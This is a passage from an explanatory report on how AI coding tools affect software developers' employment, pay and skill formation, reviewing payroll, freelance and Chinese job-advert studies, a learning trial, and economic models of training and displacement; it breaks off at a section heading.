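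This survey is slow to show a sudden change because the Bureau pools six rounds of responses, so the May 2025 estimates include some from November 2022. The Bureau brings the older pay reports up to date, but if firms had stopped hiring developers in early 2025, most of the employment responses would predate the change. The survey leaves out the self-employed, as well as year-end bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay at a big technology company. Coding agents only came into wide use during 2025, so these figures mostly describe the years when developers used chatbots and autocomplete.

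A separate survey of households also points to slower growth. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, defines coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill. It estimates how many coders there would be if they had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. This separates industry effects, such as a bank shrinking by 5% and cutting its developers by 5%, from changes specific to the occupation, such as a bank staying the same size but not replacing developers who leave. By this measure, coder employment was still growing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before.

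Three percentage points a year for three years would mean about 9% fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. The method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that affected coders in particular, such as firms correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. It also leaves out coders who would have been hired to build products that AI made possible. About 40% of coders work for firms that develop software and run computer systems for other companies, and those customers can now try building some of that software themselves.

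The government's forecasters have become less optimistic too. They expect the number of developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, down from the growth of about 15% they projected a year earlier for 2024 to 2034. Developer employment grew by 10% in just the three years to May 2025, so the new forecast implies much slower growth.

### Fewer beginners in the payroll records

Payroll records are more up to date than the official survey, and they show workers' ages. ADP, the largest American payroll company, handles payroll for firms that employ over 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of these firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, with software developers in the most exposed group.

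Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 89 they had in June 2026. This shortfall of 19% was up from 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no such gap. Employment of people aged 35–49 in exposed jobs grew about 10%, and the most exposed occupations as a whole grew about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

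Young developers have done worse than young workers in exposed jobs generally. The first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment of developers aged 22–25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, still showed large declines for this age group, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the older ones.

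Firms have mostly done this by hiring fewer beginners. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. So far, the adjustment has mainly affected people who would have become developers, and most existing developers have not had to leave skilled work. Hiring fewer beginners may also mean fewer experts later.

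Base pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, whatever the worker's age. Starting pay for young new hires shows no clear link with AI exposure. For a while, young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', perhaps because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

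Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible reasons why pay has changed so little. AI may have taken over both expert and inexpert tasks, which would push pay in opposite directions under Autor and Thompson's theory. Or pay may be slow to adjust because employers dislike cutting it. Because of this second possibility, steady pay doesn't prove that developers are safe. However, employers can lower real pay by giving raises smaller than inflation, and prices rose enough after 2022 to make that possible. If many newcomers were willing to work for much less, starting pay should have begun to reflect that by now.

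Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users of Anthropic's model Claude tended to hand over whole tasks instead of working on them with the AI, based on Anthropic's classification of conversations. A one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment for this age group, while the link for workers over 40 was close to zero. This fits the idea that AI replaces the work beginners do and leaves the rest to experienced people, but the occupations compared also differ in many other ways.

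### How much of the decline is due to AI?

The main rival explanation is interest rates. Many software companies rely on investors' money to grow, and that money becomes scarcer when rates rise. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, two papers found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those two dates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports other proposed explanations, including overhiring by technology companies and a labour market with little hiring or firing, which is hardest on people looking for a first job.

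Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changes their estimate for young workers only from 17.9% to 17.8%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture the effect on start-ups that can no longer raise money to pay their developers. The better reply is that the gap kept growing after interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

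Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the drop among young developers "is a consequence of various factors", not AI alone. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall employment, the gap becomes clear only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. The 2024 date is plausible because the AI of early 2023 could not have replaced many developers.

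They also repeated the main analysis without any computer occupations and got nearly the same result. This is good evidence that something affected young workers in exposed jobs well beyond software. But an analysis that leaves out developers can't explain why developers' jobs changed. Software had a bigger pandemic boom than most industries, and from 2022 a change in US tax law stopped companies from deducting software development costs straight away. Either could have made young developers' decline larger than AI alone would have.

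Employment in AI-exposed jobs was already following an unusual path before ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. But relative employment was back to about its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, so the boom doesn't easily explain why the decline continued for more than three years afterwards.

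Education is harder to rule out. Comparing occupations with a similar share of graduates cuts the estimated decline from 18% to 9%. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the estimate falls from 19% to 6%, and the true decline could be zero. These figures fit either of two explanations. AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Or young graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

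The firms in the sample aren't typical either. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers in 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. But in professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. Many developers work in those industries, so the payroll data are probably a better guide to them than to the whole economy. The overall number of developers in payroll data still calls for some caution, because ADP Research found that the country employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, while the official count grew strongly over those years.

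A more direct test is whether firms that adopt AI cut back on beginners more than other firms do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises two studies that reach different answers:

- Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose model of entry barriers came up earlier, also used American résumés and job adverts to compare firms. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with those that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Employers also dropped tasks that AI could do from adverts for junior jobs.
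- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

The Danish result counts against the view that AI caused the decline, since firms that promoted the tools should then have cut back on young workers more. But many employees use chatbots without encouragement, so the two groups of firms may not have differed much in actual use, and comparing them could understate AI's effect. The American comparison could overstate it, because firms that adopt AI early may have been reorganising anyway and might have hired fewer juniors without it.

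Denmark also has records that track people already in a job. In an earlier paper, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records of their earnings and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. This is some of the best evidence that the first wave of tools didn't lower existing workers' pay. It doesn't cover the agents that came later and do much more.

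Job adverts also suggest that AI did not start the decline. On the job site Indeed, US adverts for software developers more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below their pre-pandemic level by early 2025. Most of that fall had happened by the end of 2023, when AI could complete only small programming tasks by itself. AI is a less plausible explanation for the overall fall than for Westby and colleagues' finding that junior vacancies fell more than senior ones.

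### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Several technology companies have said that AI allowed them to cut staff. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found other causes for the cuts in every announcement they examined.

Block, which makes payment apps, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and said AI made smaller teams possible. But it had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, soon after an activist investor demanded lower costs. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

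New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had ticked it, covering 46 of about 25,000 workers. This is probably an undercount, because companies may have reasons not to tick the box. Firms credit AI much more readily when speaking to investors.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, but only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. They take this as a sign that executives believe the hype. They may be right, but developers can still lose their jobs because of mistaken expectations. Those losses may be temporary, since firms may have to hire again if AI does less than they expected.

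Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because firing people is expensive and loses their knowledge of the company's systems. A company can make the same reduction within a few years by not replacing people who leave. The payroll study's finding about hiring is consistent with this. The small number of AI layoffs is therefore weak evidence that AI has had little effect.

### Deciding what to build and answering for it

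Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that even perfect coding agents wouldn't lead to mass layoffs. In their view, AI speeds up only the work between deciding what to build and delivering it. Studies have found that developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time coding, so they always had a lot of other work.

They think better AI won't remove that work, for two reasons. First, once an agent can make some decision well, every competitor can use it too, so making that decision well no longer gives a firm an advantage. If any shop can have an agent design a good checkout page, shops have to compete on something harder, and people move on to that. Second, delivery requires somebody to take responsibility when software loses a customer's money, and society can use law and professional norms to insist that this is a person. To decide well or take responsibility, people also need a deep understanding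 of the system, which takes time to acquire.

This fits the small rise in releases described earlier, but it is less convincing as a prediction about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting, but one crane operator can do the lifting of a large crew. Even if software still needs people to make decisions and take responsibility, companies may need fewer engineers unless demand for software grows enough to keep them all busy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow that much, but this depends on the elasticity of demand for software, which nobody has managed to measure.

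The argument about responsibility is strongest for regulated products such as medical devices and aircraft. But if agents became more reliable than people at checking a shop's website, the shop would pay a person to do it only if a law required it, and it's hard to see who would campaign for such a law.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that lawyers or accountants will take over building software for their own fields. They note that the same prediction failed for FORTRAN and COBOL, because the hard part was judgement rather than syntax. In one set of records from open-source developers who volunteered to log their use of agents, vibe-coded changes introduced security faults at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. Because the developers volunteered, this is not a reliable average, but it supports the view that companies can't yet replace engineers with people who don't check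 the code.

They expect the work to need a mix of software skills, AI skills and knowledge of a particular field. They leave open who will adapt best, and don't promise that today's developers will keep the jobs.

### Freelancers

Developers' pay should fall first where newcomers can most easily compete. On freelance platforms such as Upwork, anyone can offer to write code without a degree or an interview, and a client can compare bids from around the world.

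Demand on these platforms fell soon after ChatGPT came out. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that job posts for writing and coding dropped by about 21% relative to posts for work that AI couldn't easily do. They also found that the remaining posts attracted roughly 9% more bids each, were for slightly more complex work, and offered about 6% more money. The extra bids could mean that newcomers were crowding in, or that the same freelancers were competing for fewer jobs. The higher budgets suggest that AI replaced the simplest jobs first, which would raise the average price even if no freelancer could charge more for the same work.

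Experience doesn't seem to have protected freelancers. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites a study, mainly of writers and designers, in which freelancers in exposed occupations lost contracts and earnings, and top-rated ones did no better than the rest. Developers may have fared better at first. Dandan Qiao, Huaxia Rui and Qian Xiong found that freelance web developers, unlike translators, gained work and income after ChatGPT's release. They suggest that a tool helps workers until it becomes good enough to do the job without them. If so, the web developers' gains may not last, because agents can now build the sort of site small businesses used to order from freelancers.

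According to Rajpal, many clients who still hire freelancers first ask an AI for what they want, then hire a freelancer to find and fix what is wrong with the result. They pay less for this than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers learn most of their skills on paid jobs, so they may also lose the practice that made them good enough to correct the AI. Rajpal expects AI agents to take over the correcting next.

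Rajpal's account rests on interviews and the history of translation, and it doesn't measure what freelance developers charge. Its most puzzling claim is that clients pay little for checking code even though checking can take more skill than writing. If good checkers are scarce, competition between clients should raise their rates. Perhaps clients who can't read code won't pay extra for a careful check because they can't tell it from a careless one. A company with senior engineers can tell the difference, so employers could pay well for the same ability even while freelance rates for checking stay low.

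### Falling pay in Beijing

The clearest sign of falling pay comes from China. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses five million job adverts from 2018 to 2024. Five AI models rated how far AI could do the tasks in each job, and the study averages those ratings for each neighbourhood. The neighbourhoods with the highest averages are Beijing's technology and finance districts, where algorithm engineers and financial analysts work.

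He and colleagues then checked whether advertised pay changed more in exposed neighbourhoods after ChatGPT came out. They used each neighbourhood's exposure in 2018 so that the effects of AI wouldn't distort the measure. In neighbourhoods one standard deviation more exposed, advertised pay fell by about 14% relative to others. The relative fall was about 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer clearly different from zero. Meanwhile, the share of high-skill jobs in the most exposed areas kept growing.

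He and colleagues call this a "high-skill trap". They argue that AI made tasks such as coding easier for less skilled people, while educated workers kept crowding into the same districts to compete for the remaining work. This argument closely resembles the claim about developers, and the pay gain associated with AI exposure was indeed smaller where workers had more education.

But this evidence has several limitations. The study compares neighbourhoods, so it can't distinguish a fall in programmers' pay from a fall in pay for everyone working nearby. Adverts record the pay employers offer, which may differ from what people earn, and a larger share of high-skill adverts reflects employers' demand but doesn't show how many people applied. Average pay in the exposed districts had also been falling since 2021, when the government was tightening control over technology companies. He and colleagues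 adjust for that crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump, and their estimate doesn't shrink, but it is hard to remove the effects of three large shocks completely with only a few years of data. A second method gave a larger effect but failed the check for earlier trends.

The smaller effect in 2024 is a problem for the theory too. AI tools improved and spread between 2023 and 2024, so if easier entry was lowering pay, the effect should have grown. He and colleagues suggest that workers had begun to adapt. Alternatively, something other than AI may have caused much of the fall in 2023.

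### Does this look like deskilling?

The American evidence looks like deskilling with entry only on the surface.

| Sign | Deskilling with entry predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Rises | Up 10% from 2022 to 2025, but only 2% after 2023 |
| Median pay | Falls | About 3% lower after inflation |
| Beginners | More of them, with less training | Fewer young developers, and fewer junior vacancies relative to senior ones |
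| Starting pay | Falls as cheaper newcomers arrive | No clear link with AI exposure for young new hires |
| Existing developers | Stay at lower pay, or leave | Mostly still in their jobs |

The timing of the changes in the first two rows is more typical of weakening demand than of mild deskilling. Between May 2022 and May 2023, the number of developers grew by 8% and their real pay hardly changed. Over the next two years, the number grew by 2% and real pay fell by about 3%. If newcomers were pushing pay down, it should have fallen fastest when the most people were joining, but it fell mainly after growth slowed.

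Median pay fell even though fewer low-paid beginners joined the occupation. Hiring fewer beginners tends to raise the median, so pay for the same developers may have fallen by somewhat more than 3%.

Autor and Thompson forecast higher pay for senior engineers, and lower pay but possibly more jobs for juniors. Their forecast fits the evidence only a little better. Senior developers have kept their jobs, but the payroll data show no large rise in their base pay. Junior jobs have become scarcer, while junior pay has held up. Web developers are closer to specialisation, since there are fewer of them and their median pay rose by 7% between 2023 and 2024. But the median could have risen just because people who made the simplest sites left.

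So far, demand for beginners seems to have fallen, partly because of AI, though the decline probably started before it. The evidence on freelancers fits falling demand better than deskilling, since orders fell at least as clearly as prices. The evidence from Beijing is the exception, and its link to programmers is indirect.

These figures don't count people who build software under other job titles, so easier tools may still have brought more people into building software. If a marketer makes her own dashboard instead of asking the company's junior developer for one, the only effect on the figures may be that the firm hires one fewer beginner.

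## Does relying on AI stop newcomers from becoming experts?

A developer who isn't hired at 23 is unlikely to be a senior developer at 33, and one who is hired but hands all the work to an AI agent may not become one either. In both cases, people end up with less skill, even if the job still requires as much as before.

This loss of skill could raise pay, counteracting the effect of easier entry. Suppose a fifth of the people who would have become experts in payment systems never do. If the elasticity of demand for experts is 1.5, employers competing for the rest would bid their pay up by about 16%. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that today's productivity gains from AI come largely from people who developed their judgement before AI existed, and there may be fewer such people in future. But a shortage raises pay only while the job still requires the missing skill, so pay won't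 rise if AI agents learn to do the experts' work first.

### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do several things at once. The two tasks were to write a timer that printed every second while other parts of the program ran, and to fetch records and handle missing ones.

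Everyone had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio and could read code and find faults in it. It didn't test writing code, because syntax is quick to look up.

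The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The largest gap was in finding errors. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what caused them, while the typical AI user ran into one.

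Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
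| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. So almost all of the harm was among those who left the thinking to the assistant. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

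The trial shows that AI can reduce learning over an hour, but it doesn't show that AI stops people becoming experts. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. Participants earned a flat $150, were told to finish as fast as possible, and had no reason to think they would use Trio again. A junior developer who has to maintain the same code next month has more reason to understand it. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents leave even less for the person to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the students who built programs with an agent did understand their code less well.

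Stopping people from using AI also proved hard. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. Advice to practise without AI may not have much effect on people working to a deadline.

A much larger trial, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, had a similar result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems. In a later exam without AI, they did 17% worse than students who had never had the tutor. Because the researchers assigned the tutor at random, it almost certainly caused the lower exam scores. Anyone who saw only the practice results would have thought the tutor was helping. The trial is weaker evidence about work,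 where people can usually keep the tool. School students may also care less about mathematics than junior developers do about their careers.

### Who pays for a beginner's training?

Even a beginner who wants to learn needs an employer willing to teach. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterward. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, explains that professional firms solved this by giving beginners simple work that was worth more than their pay and using the difference to cover the cost of teaching them. For example, a law firm could bill $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews.

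Suppose a junior developer earns $80,000 a year, and senior colleagues spend $30,000 worth of time teaching her. If her bug fixes are worth $120,000, the firm makes $10,000 in her first year. But if an agent can make the same fixes for $20,000, her work is worth only $20,000 to the firm, which loses $90,000. To break even, the firm would have to pay her no salary and charge her $10,000 to work there.

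Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when such a bargain survives in *Training in the Age of AI*. The answer depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which compares the output of a fully trained person using AI with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number, *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

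A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Imagine a trainee who can produce *x* dollars' worth of work a year and could leave at any time to earn *x* on her own. At an interest rate *r*, that option is worth *x*/*r*. If the firm keeps everything she produces, she will stay only if the value of leaving later grows as fast as money in the bank. The firm therefore has to teach her quickly enough that her output after *t* years is

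x(t) = x₀ × e^(rt)

where x₀ is what she can produce after some initial teaching. Her output grows at the same rate at which interest discounts it, so each year of training is worth x₀ to the firm in today's money. If a fully trained developer produces M, and training takes T years, then x₀ = M × e^(−rT), and the firm gains

gain = M × T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The firm first teaches the trainee enough to produce M/*e*, or 37% of an expert's output, then spreads the rest of the training over time. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, quotes the economist Luis Rayo making the same point about traditional apprenticeships: "the master is training you slowly on purpose."

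AI adds a floor, F. A trainee who would produce less than F is no use to the firm, because AI can do that work almost free. If F is below M/*e*, the firm never wanted her to start that low, so nothing changes. If F is higher, the firm has to give away more knowledge at the start, and has less left to trade for her work:

T = ln(M/F) / r

gain = F × ln(M/F) / r

With *r* at 20% a year, some invented figures give these results:

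| Trained developer's yearly output, M | AI's floor, F | M/F | Length of training | Firm's gain before onboarding costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| $200,000 | $160,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $179,000 |
| $400,000 | $160,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 years | $733,000 |

The first row is the same as it would be without AI. In the third row, AI has become nearly as good as a trained developer, and the firm will stop training people if recruiting and onboarding each one costs more than $179,000. In the last row, AI has also doubled what an expert can produce, and training is more profitable than ever even though the ratio is below *e*. Training therefore always survives when the ratio is above *e*, and it can still survive when the ratio is lower.

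Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for software. It is probably close to 1 for a hairdresser's booking page, which an agent can build almost alone. It should be much higher for a bank's payment system, where an agent's unchecked work may be worth very little. Training could therefore survive in banks while it disappears from firms that make simple websites. The ratio also changes with each new model, so a firm deciding whether to take on a trainee has to guess what the ratio will be in five years.

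### Learning from worse teachers

Beginners may learn less even if just as many of them find jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks. Each novice becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for, so novices would accept lower pay to work with a better expert. But they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skills, so their pay can't fall below zero. As a result, the best experts have more applicants than places.

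AI then takes over some of the routine tasks, so every expert needs fewer novices. Output rises at once, partly because the novices whom the best experts no longer need go to work for weaker experts, who couldn't produce at a profit before. But these novices learn weaker methods and later pass them on, so the best methods spread more slowly.

In Ide's numerical example, where a period is roughly ten years, each expert needs 1.7 novices before the new automation and 1.2 after it. Output immediately rises to 68% above what it would have been without the automation. The gain shrinks to 41% after one period and 19% after two. After three, output is slightly lower than it would have been. Ide chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't a forecast.

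AI would not do this damage if it let the best experts take on more work. If a leading developer goes from one project with three juniors to two projects with two juniors each, four people learn from her instead of three, and good methods spread faster. New kinds of work that need juniors would have the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that it matters who junior software engineers learn from. Ide cites research on a large American company that closed offices and later called staff back. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to be hired away for better jobs. The evidence that AI is moving juniors to worse teachers is much weaker. Ide relies on press reports of graduates joining smaller firms and says no study has yet tracked where the affected juniors go.

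Beginners may also turn away from the career themselves. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model an occupation in which only people who have done the junior work can do the senior work. Automating junior tasks lowers junior pay to whatever the machine costs. It raises senior pay, because seniors get cheaper help. If senior work earns 60% of the occupation's income, their formula gives the following example:

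| | Before automation | After the machine undercuts juniors by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Junior pay | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Senior pay | $60,000 | $72,700 |
| Value to a beginner who counts later pay at 70% | $82,000 | $80,900 |

Total pay over the career rises, but more of it comes later, so the career is slightly less attractive and fewer people choose it. People who are already senior get the higher pay without having had the lower pay early in their careers. If the machine becomes cheap enough, the gain in senior pay outweighs the loss in early pay, and the career becomes more attractive than before.

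In US census data, Asriyan and colleagues find that employment fell more in industries where robots and software had mainly automated junior jobs. This supports the model, but the data concern older kinds of automation. Junior developers' pay also hasn't yet fallen as the model predicts. So far, employers have mostly hired fewer of them.

### What juniors and seniors say

Two small interview studies from 2026 suggest how the simple work is disappearing. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* is based on 14 interviews in South Korea, with eight students or recent graduates and six developers with at least six years of experience. It concludes that seniors now give AI the minor bug fixes and routine features they once gave to juniors. It also finds that seniors and juniors see the problem differently, which makes it harder for either group to correct.

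Employers' requirements seem to have changed too. According to the same paper, IT job adverts in South Korea fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for beginners. In a survey, Korean software experts said that employers now put problem-solving, skill with AI and knowledge of the customer's field ahead of coding. Formal requirements can loosen, however. A study of about 11 million British job adverts, also cited in the paper, found that employers had become 15% less likely to ask for a degree for AI jobs. Newcomers may therefore need more of the judgement that people used to acquire after being hired, even if they need fewer certificates.

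The 13 interns and junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, all in Brazil, described a similar problem. They said employers increasingly want people who can judge AI's work critically, but relying on AI gave them shallow knowledge, which made that judgement difficult. They felt more capable with AI but felt less ownership of the result.

These studies are more useful for suggesting explanations than for showing how common anything is. Both teams recruited partly or wholly through people they knew. The Korean juniors hadn't started work, so they could only describe what they expected, while the Brazilians had all found jobs. Neither team interviewed an earlier generation of beginners, who may have had similar complaints about searching the web for answers.

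### Could newcomers become experts in another way?

Newcomers may be losing skills that no longer matter and gaining others that do. Programmers stopped reading machine language without harm, and the farm women at Lowell learned new skills by running the power looms. The Korean survey partly supports this view, since employers are asking for different abilities. But Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, and the biggest loss was in finding faults, a skill people need to check an agent's work. They didn't test whether the AI group got better at directing AI, so the trial can't show whether people gained something in exchange.

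There is also good experimental evidence that AI can teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised communicating with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about five sixths of the original group. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared a system designed for learning with an ordinary AI assistant. Users of the learning system had immediate learning gains about half a standard deviation larger. Its advantage over an AI set up as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

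In the empathy trial, the learner did the work and the AI commented on it. Most coding agents reverse these roles, and employers who want features quickly have little reason to change that. AI teaching is therefore more likely to help people who set aside time to learn than those who use AI just to get their work done.

Employers could redesign junior jobs so that beginners start with harder work. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says this could produce better experts than before if AI makes trained people sufficiently more capable. Universities would have to teach more of what beginners used to learn on the job, especially general principles that help them judge AI's output. Trainees could also agree to accept lower pay for some years after training, though such promises are hard to enforce.

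There is much less evidence for this than for AI's ability to teach. Garicano's essay mentions a Singaporean scheme that refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement, but gives no results. If many software firms had found a profitable way to train beginners alongside agents, the employment of young developers should have started to recover by the autumn of 2026, but it hadn't. A firm that expects a shortage of senior developers in the 2030s still has a reason to train beginners now, but only if it thinks it can keep them. Otherwise it would do better to let a competitor train them and then hire them away with higher pay.

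## Where do workers go when their skill loses its value?

Experienced developers already have the training that beginners may now miss, but their skills could lose value while they still have decades left to work. The last step of the claim is that they would then have to leave knowledge work. Testing this requires records that follow the same people for years, because an occupation's average pay can stay level even if everyone who was in it ends up earning less.

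### How an average can hide losses

Average pay can change because the people who stay earn more or less than before, because newcomers earn more or less than the stayers did, or because the people who left did:

Δ average = s × Δw + e × (wₑ − w) − x × (wₓ − w)

Here w is the stayers' previous pay, and Δw is the change in it. Stayers make up a share s of the new workforce. Entrants make up the rest, e, and earn wₑ. Leavers made up a share x of the old workforce and earned wₓ.

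Suppose three occupations each start with 100 workers who earn $110,000 on average:

| | Stayers | Leavers | Entrants | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-paid workers leave | 80, down from $120,000 to $110,000 | 20, who earned $70,000 | None | $110,000 |
| Cheaper newcomers arrive | 100, still on $110,000 | None | 25, on $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Better-paid newcomers arrive | 80, down from $110,000 to $105,000 | 20, who earned $110,000 | 40, on $120,000 | $110,000 |

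In the first row, average pay stays the same although every worker who stayed has lost $10,000. In the second, it falls by 9% although nobody has lost anything. In the third, all of the original workers have either left or taken a pay cut, even though the occupation has grown by a fifth and its average pay is unchanged.

### Losing out in a growing occupation

Something like the case in the third row seems to have happened in many American occupations. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, linked Social Security earnings records to a government survey that asks people about their occupation. This gave them about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55, from 1981 to 2016. To find out which jobs new technology affected, they compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They treated patents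 that resembled routine tasks as labour-saving and those that resembled non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, meaning the technology helps people do the work.

They then compared workers of the same age and with similar past earnings whose jobs had different exposure to these patents. The table compares workers with high exposure (the 90th percentile) to workers with median exposure.

| | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
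|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Existing workers' earnings, over five years | −2.2% to −2.9% | −1% to −1.7% |
| Newcomers' earnings, relative to similar existing workers | No clear effect | +2.4% to +4.1% |

Measured by average pay, the loss from labour-saving technology appears to be only about 0.4% over five years. This figure leaves out most of the damage because some of the people who lost out were no longer counted in the average.

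Labour-saving technology hurt workers of all ages and pay levels about equally. Labour-augmenting technology hardly affected workers under 35 or those who earned less than the median for their job, but the top 5% of earners in each job lost 4.6%. Kogan and colleagues think that these people were paid well for mastering the old technology, and that newcomers had the skills for the new one.

This suggests a risk for senior developers, even though Autor and Thompson expect their pay to rise. A developer who earns a lot for knowing one programming framework inside out could lose much of that advantage to an agent that knows it too, while one who knows which designs fail under heavy use should be safer. So far, payroll data show no fall in employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs, but the losses that Kogan and colleagues measured built up over five years or more.

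A loss of 2% or 3% wouldn't push anybody out of knowledge work if it were spread evenly, but a few people bear much of it. Kogan and colleagues couldn't see why people had left their jobs, so they counted those who changed employer and whose earnings growth was in the bottom fifth. About 170 in every 1,000 workers met both conditions within five years, and high exposure to labour-saving technology added another 11. Earnings in this group fell by about 60%, partly because of time without work. A developer on the median salary of $135,980 would have about $54,000 a year left after such a loss, close to the median for all American workers.

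New technology also made whole industries more productive, which raised earnings even for workers whose tasks it didn't affect. Some exposed workers may therefore have gained more than they lost. The study dates each technology by its patent, so it doesn't show when firms began using the technology.

### Losing out in a shrinking occupation

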